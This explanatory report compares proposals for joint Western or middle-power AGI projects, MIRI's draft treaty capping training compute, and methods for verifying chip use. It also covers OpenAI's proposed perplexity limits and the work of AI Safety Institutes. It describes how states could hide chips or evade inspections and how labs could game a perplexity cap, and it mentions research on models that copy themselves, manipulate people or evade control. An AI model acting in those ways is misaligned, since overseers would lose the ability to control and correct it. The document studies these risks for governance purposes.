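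Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. A few major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders. These include what goals and values to give the AI, when to deploy a model and whether to release its weights.

The founders' agreement is a stronger check on American power than the two-thirds vote. If companies bought the whole 23%, countries would hold only 77% of the shares, and the United States would have 52/77 of the votes, or 67.5%, enough to reach two-thirds alone. MacAskill's draft treaty mentions only the two-thirds vote, so governments that signed it as written might be unable to restrain the United States.

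MacAskill also proposes physical checks, in case the United States tried to take over the project once it had AGI. Each founder would hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States, and all the founders' leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres.

These checks may matter more than the voting rules, because a government that seized the project would ignore the rules. But the checks are unproven, and MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only if it is technically feasible. A model normally has to be decrypted to run, so whoever controlled a working data centre might be able to copy it. Soldiers who occupied the American sites might also be able to disconnect the kill switches.

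It is not obvious why the United States would agree to any of this. MacAskill argues that it would keep most of the control while sharing the cost, attracting foreign researchers and securing its supply of chips. Its allies could also pressure it by refusing to sell it chip-making equipment, forbidding their citizens to work on a purely American project or starting a project of their own.

He admits that such threats are far outside today's politics, but thinks they would become more likely if governments believed superintelligence was close, because countries that expected to lose all their power would take risks that seem absurd now. MacAskill supports an international project only tentatively and says the details of his proposal are "almost certainly off-base". He mainly wants a workable plan ready in case a crisis suddenly makes governments want one.

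### Belfield's allied partnership

Belfield proposes a joint project closer to an ordinary defence programme. He compares it to the F-35 programme, in which Lockheed Martin builds fighter jets for the United States and several allies. The allies share the costs, and those that pay more get more of the technology, and get it earlier. He would combine the project with an inspection agency and a chip agreement modelled on nuclear institutions.

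The AI partnership would include the United States, Britain, some European Union countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, along with the leading chip, cloud and AI companies. The data centres would probably be in the United States, where American security agencies would guard them. The US government would make the decisions after consulting its partners, who could object or withdraw. People in member countries would use the finished model over the internet, or licensed organizations there would run copies of it.

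The partners would order the next generation of chips in advance, carry out one pilot training run and invest more if it went well. Later, chip makers would sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else. Governments would not have to ban private frontier training, because companies outside the partnership would lack the chips for it.

Belfield ranks this plan against a private project and a purely national one on seven qualities, from 1 (best) to 3 (worst).

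| Quality | Private | National | Allied |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Legitimate | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Secure against theft | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Safe | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause a race | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Unlikely to cause conflict | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Hard to misuse | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Feasible | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Belfield considers a project legitimate if people widely accept it as fair and it spreads the benefits of AI broadly. Companies do badly on legitimacy because a few private owners would make decisions that affect everyone. A national project is the most secure, since a state can vet its staff strictly, but it ranks worst on racing and conflict because other states would expect its owner to use AGI against them. The allied project is the hardest to set up.

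These are Belfield's judgements, and some of them depend on how much power the allies would have. He argues that a rival would be less afraid of a surprise attack by an allied project, because a president could not secretly persuade several governments and companies to join one. But in the partnership Belfield considers most likely, the president would not need their consent. The allies might notice the preparations and leave, which would warn the rival without protecting it. MacAskill's split weights and kill switches would give the allies a better chance of stopping an attack.

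### Concentrated power, leaks and slow decisions

Either plan could replace several competing labs with one project, and whoever controlled that project would be extraordinarily powerful. Belfield replies that rising costs are already concentrating frontier AI in a few very large companies, and that Congress and the courts would have to supervise the partnership closely.

MacAskill argues that a coalition of democracies is less likely to become a dictatorship than a single democracy. If one in ten democratic leaders would seize absolute power given the chance, a single country would face a 10% risk. In a coalition of nine countries, the chance that a majority of leaders would do so is below 0.1%, assuming their ambitions are independent. The argument is much weaker if one country has 52% of the votes, because its leader could then make most of the decisions alone.

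Adding members also adds people who could leak the project's secrets. Klaus Fuchs, one of the most important Soviet spies in the Manhattan Project, was a German refugee with British citizenship. Belfield answers that the United States already shares very sensitive intelligence with its closest allies and could require equally strict security for this project. Such security might exclude many of the foreign researchers the project hoped to attract by including allies, because many secure American government sites admit only citizens, and some only people born in the country.

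Joint decisions can be slow. The F-35 is notorious for delays and cost overruns, and Belfield expects that a project requiring unanimous agreement could become deadlocked. He and MacAskill would both let the United States decide most questions alone, which would make the project faster but give the other members less control. Some slowness might be welcome in a project meant to allow time for safety work, but only if no rival is close behind.

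### Could middle powers do it without the United States?

Middle powers are countries with wealth, technology or diplomatic weight but no leading AGI programme. Many of them rely on American AI, which they could lose suddenly. In June 2026, the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5 over a domestic security worry, using export controls that also cut off US allies. In *The Moonshot*, Leicht (2026) thinks the government did not seriously consider the effect on them.

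*A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025), by Abecassis, Barry, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes that such countries build frontier models together. It argues that if they adopt American or Chinese AI, its owners can cut off the service, copy sensitive data or demand worse terms of trade. If they avoid it, the paper argues, their economies and armed forces may fall behind.

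The countries that might form a coalition have some leverage. The Dutch company ASML makes machines that advanced chip factories cannot currently replace. South Korea is a leading producer of memory chips, and Japan supplies chipmaking materials and equipment. Canada, France and the Nordic countries have plenty of electricity for data centres. Public authorities in the European Union spend about €2 trillion a year on goods and services, and could spend some of that money on a shared AI supplier.

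A coalition's AI talent is harder to count. According to Abecassis and colleagues, 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. But this count includes people who left for American labs long ago, whom a coalition could try to bring home but doesn't yet have.

Compute is the main weakness. The same paper gives the United States about 75% of the world's AI compute, China 15% and the European Union 5%. It suggests that facilities the European Union had already promised, worth more than €20 billion, could support frontier development if members coordinated their use, though keeping up would probably take much more. It forecast five very large European data centres by 2027. According to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026), the European Commission did not invite bids until July 2026, for up to seven centres, and the first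 should open around mid-2028.

Leicht estimates that a serious attempt would cost about $500 billion over four years. More than half would buy and house some three million advanced chips. Another $65 billion would pay for staff, including pay packages of hundreds of millions of dollars each for about seven founders, and $80 billion would fund energy subsidies and other payments to keep voters' support. These are rough guesses, but they seem more realistic than €20 billion, since Brookings expects five American companies to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone.

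Leicht would start with the European Union, Canada and Australia. He doubts that Britain, Japan and South Korea would join reliably, because they depend on the United States for security. Washington might also tempt members away, for example by offering Britain new data centres and exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, members would commit most of their money in advance and lose it if they left.

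The project would still need American chips. Leicht proposes a "coercion shield", a threat to withhold the machines and materials needed to make chips if the United States blocked their sale to the coalition. He hopes this would lead Nvidia, the main American chip designer, to advocate for the project in Washington. The threat could work, but the coalition would be risking its strongest source of leverage on a single project.

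Leicht thinks a cheaper project that stayed a few months behind the best American models would not solve the problem. If the United States kept its best models to itself, the coalition would still lack models that good, and it would find it harder to copy models it had no access to. If the United States sold them freely, members could buy them instead. Leicht still expects governments to reject the full plan, because they would have to risk their finances on technology they consider speculative.

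Brookings recommends a more modest coalition that would share some compute and models but concentrate on AI for factories, hospitals, power grids and other critical systems. Countries would get access in return for their contributions, and large decisions would need a supermajority so that no member could dominate the coalition or block a decision alone. Brookings also advises against using chip equipment as a threat, because doing so might provoke the confrontation the coalition wants to avoid. The plan would make middle powers less dependent but would not produce a joint AGI project.

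No coalition of middle powers was jointly developing AGI by early December 2026. The closest was smaller-scale cooperation, such as the Sovereign Technology Alliance between Canada and Germany (Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, *Will Canada govern AI for the public good*). In October, Canadian foreign-policy experts were still urging Canada and the European Union to outline a "Middle Power Charter" (Tapscott, 2026, *Middle Powers in the New Technology Order*). Many countries had joined Pax Silica, but that group is led by the United States and concerned with the security of technology supply chains.

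### Would China feel safer?

The history of Intelsat is weak evidence of how an excluded rival would react to a joint AGI project. Most of the Soviet Union's long-distance communications were domestic, so it had little need for an international network. It didn't launch a competitor, Intersputnik, until 1971, and Intersputnik remained small. Intelsat also gave the United States no new way to defeat the Soviet Union, whereas Chinese leaders might expect AGI to give the United States a way to defeat China.

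MacAskill offers China better terms. China could buy shares and vote, and he leaves Taiwan out of the founding group to make China's membership easier. Even as a non-member, China could buy access to some of the models, trade in AI products and receive part of the profits, and members would promise not to use AI to violate its sovereignty. In return, it would have to refrain from cyberattacks on members and show that it was not training models above the threshold without permission. Countries that refused these conditions would be shut out of all AI-related trade.

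The financial part of the offer is small. Countries in good standing would split the 10% set aside for them, half equally and half by population. China, with about a sixth of the world's people, would get roughly 1% of the project, compared with 52% for the United States.

The promise about sovereignty would matter much more, but China would have to trust a project in which the United States made most of the decisions. It would also have to give up its own frontier models, its main protection if the promise failed. The required verification could be another obstacle. According to Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, China cannot accept verification that gives outsiders access to confidential model weights and training processes.

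MacAskill recognizes that his project might cause racing or conflict because China would be less likely to join it than a UN-led one. He still prefers it because he thinks a UN project is less feasible and would give authoritarian states more influence. But Chinese planners could see a very large American-led training programme as much like the national project it was meant to replace.

Belfield would exclude China and continue to restrict its access to advanced chips. He admits that China might feel threatened, and that a rival that could not win would have to accept American dominance, negotiate or threaten to retaliate. To reassure China, the partnership could announce its large training runs, share edited risk assessments and test results, and eventually allow inspections. These measures would help if China mainly feared a secret or careless programme, but would do little if it feared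 a successful one, because the United States could still use a safe AGI against it.

The timing makes this worse, because Belfield leaves agreements with adversaries to the fifth and last stage, after the partnership has absorbed most other frontier projects. China could spend years watching the partnership's lead grow before it received any binding assurance, and during those years it would have the most reason to race or sabotage the project.

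A project run by middle powers would probably frighten China less than one run by the United States. But it would add a competitor, which usually makes disaster more likely in the race model. It would also leave two powerful states outside the project instead of one, and the United States might speed up to stay ahead. MacAskill's list of ways allies could put pressure on Washington includes threatening to cut corners on safety or to sell model weights to China.

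The risk of excluding China depends largely on whether it is already racing to build AGI. If it is secretly racing as fast as it can, excluding it would do little harm, and the coalition would benefit from a longer lead. If it is not yet racing, as Rendall and colleagues believe, the coalition could provoke it to start. Rival blocs are already forming around AI more generally. Brookings counts 24 signatories of Pax Silica and 29 founders of a competing organization led by China.

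A coalition could lower this risk by negotiating with China before starting its largest training runs, and by accepting limits on its own work that Chinese inspectors could check. MacAskill's plan requires countries outside the project to accept such inspections but does not offer them the right to inspect the project.

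## Could rival states agree on limits and check that they are kept?

Rival states could agree to limit AI training, and they could check most of the limits, because training a frontier model takes thousands of scarce chips in large buildings. They would find it much harder to check research by small teams, work on military bases and gradual improvements in algorithms. Neither the United States nor China has wanted strict limits yet, so verification methods are mainly preparation for a time when they might.

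### MIRI's draft treaty

The most detailed proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team. They want governments to postpone superintelligence until researchers know how to control it, which might take decades.

The United States and China would lead a coalition that other countries could join. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only those two countries stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. The United States and China would form an Executive Council in which each had a veto. A technical body under the council would keep registers of chips, coordinate inspections and adjust the limits.

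The main limits concern the number of arithmetic operations in a training run:

| Training run | Rule |
| --- | --- |
| Up to 10²² operations | No restriction |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | The developer hands over its code and data for review, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ | Ban |

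These caps are low. The ban starts at a hundredth of the level at which Biden's order required companies to report training runs. Training DeepSeek's V3 model, released in December 2024, took about three times the compute at which the ban starts. Countries could keep using their existing models but could not improve them much. Scher and colleagues chose low caps because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it.

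Better algorithms would gradually make a cap on operations ineffective. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the operations needed to reach a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. Members would therefore also restrict research that makes general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train. They would also restrict work on better AI chips and on training one model across scattered sites. Research on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, could continue.

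Any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a facility that the technical body knows about. Governments would have 120 days to find and declare these clusters. The owners would keep their chips and could use them for permitted work. Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and countries would report transfers of chips 14 days in advance.

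Countries that refused to join would normally be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them. If any country seemed to be working towards superintelligence, members would usually begin with sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If these failed, Scher and colleagues' proposal would let members sabotage that country's computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres, and the other members would promise not to retaliate. A member could leave with 12 months' notice but would have to hand over or disable its large clusters during that time.

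Such threats would be credible against a small country but much less so against the two leading countries, the United States and China. As Mazarr argued about MAIM, neither could destroy the other's AI industry without nuclear weapons. The main deterrent to cheating would be that the race would resume if either country caught the other.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the agreement would give up useful AI and the American lead, risk leaking secrets, and give governments tools that authoritarians could abuse. They think the alternative is worse, since one to ten people might end up controlling a superintelligence that a company built. They also say the political will for the agreement does not exist. Governments could work toward it in stages, starting with joint declarations and shared information about risks, then giving each other advance notice of large training runs, and only then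 negotiating caps.

### Belfield's two treaty bodies

Belfield would let frontier development continue under supervision. He proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities to check that countries are not diverting material to weapons. He also proposes a supporting Secure Chips Agreement modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose members may export nuclear material only to countries that accept the IAEA's safeguards.

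The agency would write common standards for large training runs, check that companies and states follow them, and help more countries benefit from AI. It would start by checking paperwork, asking, for example, whether a company had protected a dangerous model as securely as it had promised. Later it would monitor chips remotely, and eventually its inspectors would visit the largest data centres and examine randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering.

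Under the chip agreement, countries would accept this supervision in exchange for the best AI chips. Each chip would have a unique number, and its makers and sellers would report every transfer to a registry. Reports from six companies (Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta) would be enough to start the registry. If a chip disappeared, the last recorded holder would be responsible. Belfield thinks these controls would be a small burden, because only about one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip. It would also be hard to get around them by stockpiling, since advanced AI chips go out of date within a few years.

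The proposal's main weakness is that it would probably leave China out, at least at first. Belfield expects this because the United States and its allies would worry about Chinese spying, and because China objects to American controls on chip exports. The two bodies would stop allies from undercutting one another's standards but would not check the country those allies fear most. China could later regain access to the chips by accepting supervision, which would be better for it than the current export controls. But that access will become less valuable as China learns to make good AI chips itself.

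Institutions like these also take a long time to build. The IAEA began work in 1957 but did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield calls the slow growth of such a regime realistic, which is probably right, but that pace would be far too slow if AGI arrived within a few years.

### Finding the chips

Inspectors first have to find the chips. Scher and colleagues say data centres with more than 100,000 H100 chips, or the equivalent, are hard to hide. Intelligence agencies could probably find centres with 10,000. It is unclear whether they could find 1,000 chips, and finding fewer than 100 may be quite difficult.

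Inspectors could also trace chips forwards from the factories that make them. ASML makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of those chips. If sales records showed that a country's buyers had received 500,000 AI chips but the country declared only 450,000, inspectors would ask to see the other 50,000 or proof that they had been destroyed. The records would not include smuggled chips or chips from a secret factory, though a modern chip factory is hard to hide.

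Belfield describes a way to check where a chip is. An inspector sends the chip a coded question and times the answer. No signal travels faster than light, so a chip that answers within two thousandths of a second must be within 300 kilometres of the inspector. A cheat could make a chip look farther away by delaying the answer, but not closer.

Under MIRI's draft agreement, a country that suspected an undeclared site could ask for a challenge inspection. The host would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's approval, up to 20 times a year. But the council decides by consensus, and the United States and China both sit on it, so either could block an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues adapted the procedure from the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote to stop it.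 A similar rule would make the AI agreement much more convincing, but the two governments would be less likely to sign it.

### Checking what the chips are doing

A nuclear inspector can measure how enriched a uranium sample is and tell whether it is suitable for a power station or a bomb. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that a forbidden computation leaves no such physical trace in a data centre.

Inspectors would also have very little time to catch a violation. On Scher and colleagues' assumptions about efficiency, 16 H100s would need about two years to reach the limit of 10²⁴ operations. A declared data centre with 100,000 H100s would need about three hours, and could complete a run of 10²⁶ operations in 12 days. Annual visits would be useless against a government that had decided to cheat, so inspectors would have to monitor large data centres continuously or confirm that the chips were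 switched off.

Some kinds of monitoring reveal very little about what chips are computing. With the methods of 2025, chips have to exchange much more data to train a model than to run one, so inspectors could require slow cables between them to limit training. Inspectors could also measure electricity use and network traffic from outside the machines. Belfield also mentions sending puzzles to randomly chosen chips. A late answer suggests that a chip is busy with undeclared work, without showing the auditor what that work is.

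For a stronger check, the operator would keep a record of each computing job, and inspectors would rerun a random sample on site and compare the results. If 5% of the records were false, checking 60 at random would give about a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. The inspectors would learn whether the results matched, but they would not take away copies of the code, data or model weights.

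Some secrets would still be at risk. MIRI's draft would let the technical body ask for copies of models trained with between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations, but Chatham House judges that China cannot accept outside access to confidential weights. This conflict might be manageable, because these models would be far behind the ones companies most want to protect.

Chips could eventually do part of the monitoring. Hastings-Woodhouse describes designs that would stop working without a current licence, connect only to a fixed group of other chips, or block forbidden jobs. She cites an estimate that about 18 months of concerted research could produce convincing prototypes of the last kind. Scher and colleagues think it would take two to five years to make such devices secure against a state that controls the building they are in. People would have to do the monitoring on site until then.

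It is harder to police the use of existing models. In 2025 Scher and colleagues could still treat this as a secondary problem, because the models of the time did not seem able to advance AI research much. By July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies had signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which says leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. A country with a model that could do this could make progress without a large training run. To rule that out, inspectors would need to know what the model was working on, and governments and companies would be far less willing to reveal that than their electricity use.

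### Witnesses and spies

Some violations would be discovered only if someone disclosed them. Members of MIRI's coalition would offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, forbid retaliation and set up confidential reporting channels. American and Chinese officials could also interview researchers and track where they work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier development. If 50 of these critical researchers left their jobs and stopped publishing, foreign intelligence agencies would probably notice.

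Whistleblowing would be most dangerous in the countries where it would be most useful. A researcher in an authoritarian country may doubt that their relatives could get out in time. The draft also lets a researcher's home government oversee interviews to prevent misconduct, but few people would reveal a secret programme in front of an official from the government running it.

Scher and colleagues' proposal relies heavily on satellites, intercepted communications and other ordinary intelligence work. The United States and China would each run their own verification effort and receive everything the technical body learned. This is sensible, since neither would trust an international organization alone with its survival. But to persuade anyone else that a site was suspicious, each might have to reveal how its spies knew about it.

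Even with all these methods, a country could hide a few dozen chips, a small team working on a new kind of algorithm, or activity inside an existing military computing centre. A few dozen chips would not matter much at first. But if algorithms kept improving at their past rate for three years, the 16 chips that now need two years to reach the limit could train an equally capable model in about four weeks. Progress can also come in sudden jumps. By one estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the necessary computation by a factor of seven, about two years' progress at the usual rate.

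MIRI's plan therefore depends on the research ban, which is also the part that inspectors would find hardest to check. The caps would probably hold for some years against any project that needed a large data centre. How long they lasted would depend on whether governments could slow the spread of ideas, which they have rarely managed for long.

### Would a superintelligence project stand out?

Katzke and Futerman are more optimistic about verification. They draw on research by the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who found that arms control works best when a weapon is easy to distinguish from civilian technology and is not widely used in the economy. Otherwise, inspectors have to see so much that their visits threaten the host's security. Katzke and Futerman think AI in general meets neither condition, but a project to build superintelligence would meet both, because it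 would need the very largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on its product.

The first half of this claim is only partly true, because the largest data centres are also used for civilian work. A company trains its next commercial model with the same chips, buildings and staff that it would use to pursue superintelligence, and several companies say openly that they are doing both. An inspector could recognize a huge training run but not its purpose. Scher and colleagues get around this by treating any unauthorized run above their cap as an attempt at superintelligence. Their rule is easy to apply only because it also stops ordinary commercial progress.

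The spread of AI makes limits harder to check. Hospitals, banks and ministries need data centres to run their models, and many of those centres could switch to training. Katzke and Futerman suggest keeping large training clusters away from the computers that run military AI, so that inspectors could visit the clusters without seeing the military computers. This would help, but a government could still convert the computers that inspectors never saw to training.

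Katzke and Futerman recognize that better algorithms, or training spread over many sites, could make a project harder to distinguish. Their claim that a project can be distinguished was reasonable for the methods of 2024, but it becomes less reasonable every year unless governments also restrict research.

They also argue that verification can be far from perfect and still be enough, because in a trust dilemma a country needs only some confidence in its rival's restraint. Knowing that the rival fears the same disaster could provide part of that confidence. This is a good reason not to reject an agreement merely because it has gaps. But a government that thinks it could control superintelligence may be tempted to exploit those gaps, so its rival would need to discover cheating early enough to respond. In a large data centre, that could mean within days.

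### Lessons from nuclear arms control

The first attempt to control nuclear weapons failed. In June 1946 Bernard Baruch, the American delegate to the UN Atomic Energy Commission, proposed that an international authority own or manage every dangerous stage of atomic energy, from the uranium mines onwards. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working, and no country could veto the punishment of a violator. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto. It was also building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

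The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that an agreement is hardest to reach when one side already has the weapon, because the side that has it wants controls before it disarms and the other wants disarmament first. The United States and China could still accept limits on superintelligence at the same time, because neither has built it. MIRI's draft keeps the veto that the Soviet Union insisted on, which makes the agreement easier to sign but leaves the problem with challenge inspections unsolved.

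The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 is more encouraging. In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed to limit underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons, but they disagreed about how to measure an explosion. In August 1988 Soviet scientists measured an American test in Nevada, and a month later American scientists measured a Soviet one in Kazakhstan. The treaty came into force in 1990. American and Chinese engineers could run a similar exercise in a data centre set aside for the purpose, with each side trying to detect a forbidden job run by the other. The jobs could use an old model that neither side minded exposing. Hastings-Woodhouse would put such work outside any secret AGI project, so that people without the highest clearances, including foreigners, could take part.

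Nuclear governance also shows the value of limiting only what the parties can detect. The 1963 test ban left out underground explosions because they were too hard to monitor. An AI agreement could begin with the largest clusters and extend to smaller ones as inspection improved. Scher and colleagues consider this but worry that a slow start would give states time to hide chips.

Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies are leading AI policy astray, but she finds one parallel useful. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But the president would cause the harm directly, whereas much of the harm from a released model would come later, from other people misusing it. A nuclear treaty can therefore focus on a few governments. Limits on AI have to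 take effect before release, because nobody can recall downloaded weights.

Tooze (2026), in *Against historic normalization*, distrusts the analogy between AI and the nuclear arms race because it is comforting. We already know that the superpowers managed that race without destroying themselves. LaRoche and Panda (2026), in *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, think governing AI at home is more urgent than building international frameworks. The two tasks overlap, since the United States cannot credibly promise China a cap on training without a law that makes American companies obey it.

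### OpenAI's proposal to limit perplexity

In late 2026 the companies began to discuss limits of their own. On November 23, *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Jakub Pachocki had suggested measuring progress by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. A week later Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, called on labs to agree how far AI may surpass people and to put safeguards in place before each further step (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). They argued that people might be unable to control even a perfectly well-intentioned AI if it were far beyond their understanding (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). The limits could rise as safety methods and people's own abilities improved.

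To measure perplexity, a tester shows a model some text and records the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. (In practice, models predict pieces of words.) If those probabilities are p₁ to pₙ, then

perplexity = (1/p₁ × 1/p₂ × … × 1/pₙ)^(1/n).

If a model gave three successive words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, its perplexity would be the cube root of 2 × 4 × 8, which is 4. On average, its predictions would be as uncertain as a choice among four equally likely words. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit would set a minimum perplexity, and a lab could go below it only by showing that its safeguards were good enough.

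A limit on perplexity would be harder to get around with better algorithms than a cap on operations. If a lab found an algorithm that trained equally good models with a tenth of the chips, the number of operations would fall but the perplexity would stay the same, so the perplexity limit would still apply.

But perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable, and a limit on it would push labs towards reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for succeeding at tasks. This can make a model much better at programming or research without improving its prediction of ordinary text. A lab could stop lowering perplexity just above the permitted minimum and put the rest of its effort into reinforcement learning.

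This loophole seems large enough to rule out perplexity as the only limit. A perplexity limit could still be useful alongside a cap on operations and tests of dangerous abilities, since a lab would find it harder to game all three. Between hostile states, though, inspectors could measure the perplexity only of models they knew about, so they would still have to find the chips.

The labs may not agree on any measure. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* predicts that OpenAI will find it hard to pace AI at all, let alone to get every frontier developer to do so together. *Pacing the Frontier* says the world still lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development, and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them.

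### Would a state-run project be harder to verify?

A national project would be easier to verify in a few ways. There would be fewer sites and one organization to deal with, and the government could stop the work with a single order. Its chips could also be traced, because even a classified programme would probably have bought them from suppliers with sales records.

In most other ways, nationalization would make compliance harder to check. When companies build AI, their government can demand records, question staff and prosecute offenders. It also has some reason to help inspectors, because it loses little by exposing a company that has broken the rules. A government that runs the project itself would have to expose its own violations. Company researchers also change jobs, talk to journalists and sometimes resign in public, while employees of a secret programme can go to prison for describing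 their work.

Scher and colleagues expect armed forces and spy agencies to resist monitoring of their data centres. Scher and colleagues would let sensitive sites have more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors, though they recognize that other members might see this as unfair. This exception would also tempt a government to call its AGI project a military site. Before the late 1980s, Soviet leaders were generally unwilling to admit foreign inspectors to military sites.

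A government that had promised to accept inspectors could design its national project to be easy to inspect, with training in separate buildings and monitoring devices on every chip. It would be much harder to make these changes to a secret project already running. In 2025 Scher and colleagues thought that large secret state-run AI facilities probably did not exist yet, but that governments might build them once they recognized the strategic importance of superintelligence.

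## What do AI Safety Institutes do, and how do they work together?

AI Safety Institutes test advanced models, study their risks and tell governments what they find. Most of them cannot make a company hand over a model or stop its release. The ten members of an international network, which include Britain and the United States but not China, share testing methods. Any agreement to limit dangerous AI abilities would need this kind of work, because inspectors would have to use tests that both sides accepted.

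### Researchers rather than regulators

Britain set up the first AI Safety Institute. In 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind at 10 Downing Street. According to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), he recalled that the pace of AI development had surprised even them. He announced the institute that November at a summit at Bletchley Park, and the Biden administration announced an American one the same week. Japan, Singapore, Canada, South Korea and others followed within about a year.

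An AI Safety Institute runs tests, as a regulator does, but companies may ignore them. An Associated Press report, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), compares this with car safety, where the federal road-safety agency crashes cars into walls, publishes the results and sets national standards. Britain's AI Security Institute says in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not want to impose requirements on developers. It hopes to help the industry agree on good practice, which might later become formal standards.

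This weakness has some advantages. A company may be more willing to give access to an unreleased model to scientists who can't fine it, though it can also withdraw that access. And a government can learn about the technology before deciding what the law should say.

The European Union is an exception. Its AI Office belongs to the Network but also enforces the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, and the European Commission can fine companies that break them.

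### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT). Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency. In the autumn of 2026, CAISI was renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), where "Super Intelligence" again means AI in general.

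| | UK AI Security Institute | CAISSI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly budget | £66 million | $10 million |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | A very small team with no permanent director |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
| Access to unreleased models | Voluntary agreements with major developers | Voluntary agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI |
| Work completed | More than 30 models tested by July 2026 | More than 40 evaluations by May 2026 |
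| Publication of results | Continuing | Stopped by August 2026 |

The British figures come from the AI Security Institute itself and from DSIT's annual report (2026). The two totals for completed work are not directly comparable, because an institute can evaluate one model several times.

The British institute also has priority access to public computing projects worth more than £1.5 billion. In October, HM Treasury promised it an additional £120 million (*Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), more than CAISSI would receive in ten years at its current funding rate.

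CAISI's main advantage is that most frontier labs are American. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the first two agreements with it in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*. The Trump administration has since renegotiated both. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, from May 2026, says that developers frequently supply models with reduced or no safeguards, so that evaluators can see what the models could do for someone who bypassed them. The centre can test in classified settings, and specialists from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce.

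But the centre has lost two directors since April 2026. The government fired the first within days of hiring him, and the second resigned after a few months. The head of NIST is now also acting director. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had stopped publishing its reports. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften or suppress findings that embarrass AI companies, while others think closer ties to the president could bring the centre more money and influence.

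The White House has been similarly secretive about its rules for voluntary testing. It finalized them in August but had not published them in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), so outsiders had little way to judge how demanding the tests were.

Britain has the opposite problem, with plenty of money and staff but less influence over the companies. In July, DSIT reported that the institute had access agreements with the major frontier developers. Two months later, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed reports that neither company would let the institute test its new models. It was the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* reports that the Liberal Democrat leader raised the matter with Prime Minister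 Andy Burnham in Parliament.

The companies kept some ties with the British government. In October the Treasury said they would give a new biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. But the reported refusals show that an access agreement does not guarantee access to any particular model. Also in October, Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, asked whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew.

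### What the new names signalled

The British institute, the American one and the Network have all dropped "safety" from their names. The UK AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Ministers wanted it to concentrate on crime and national security and to leave bias and free speech alone. But Kyle, then technology secretary, wrote to Parliament that danger might come from the models themselves as well as from people misusing them. The institute still studies loss of control, including whether models can copy themselves, manipulate people or evade attempts to control them.

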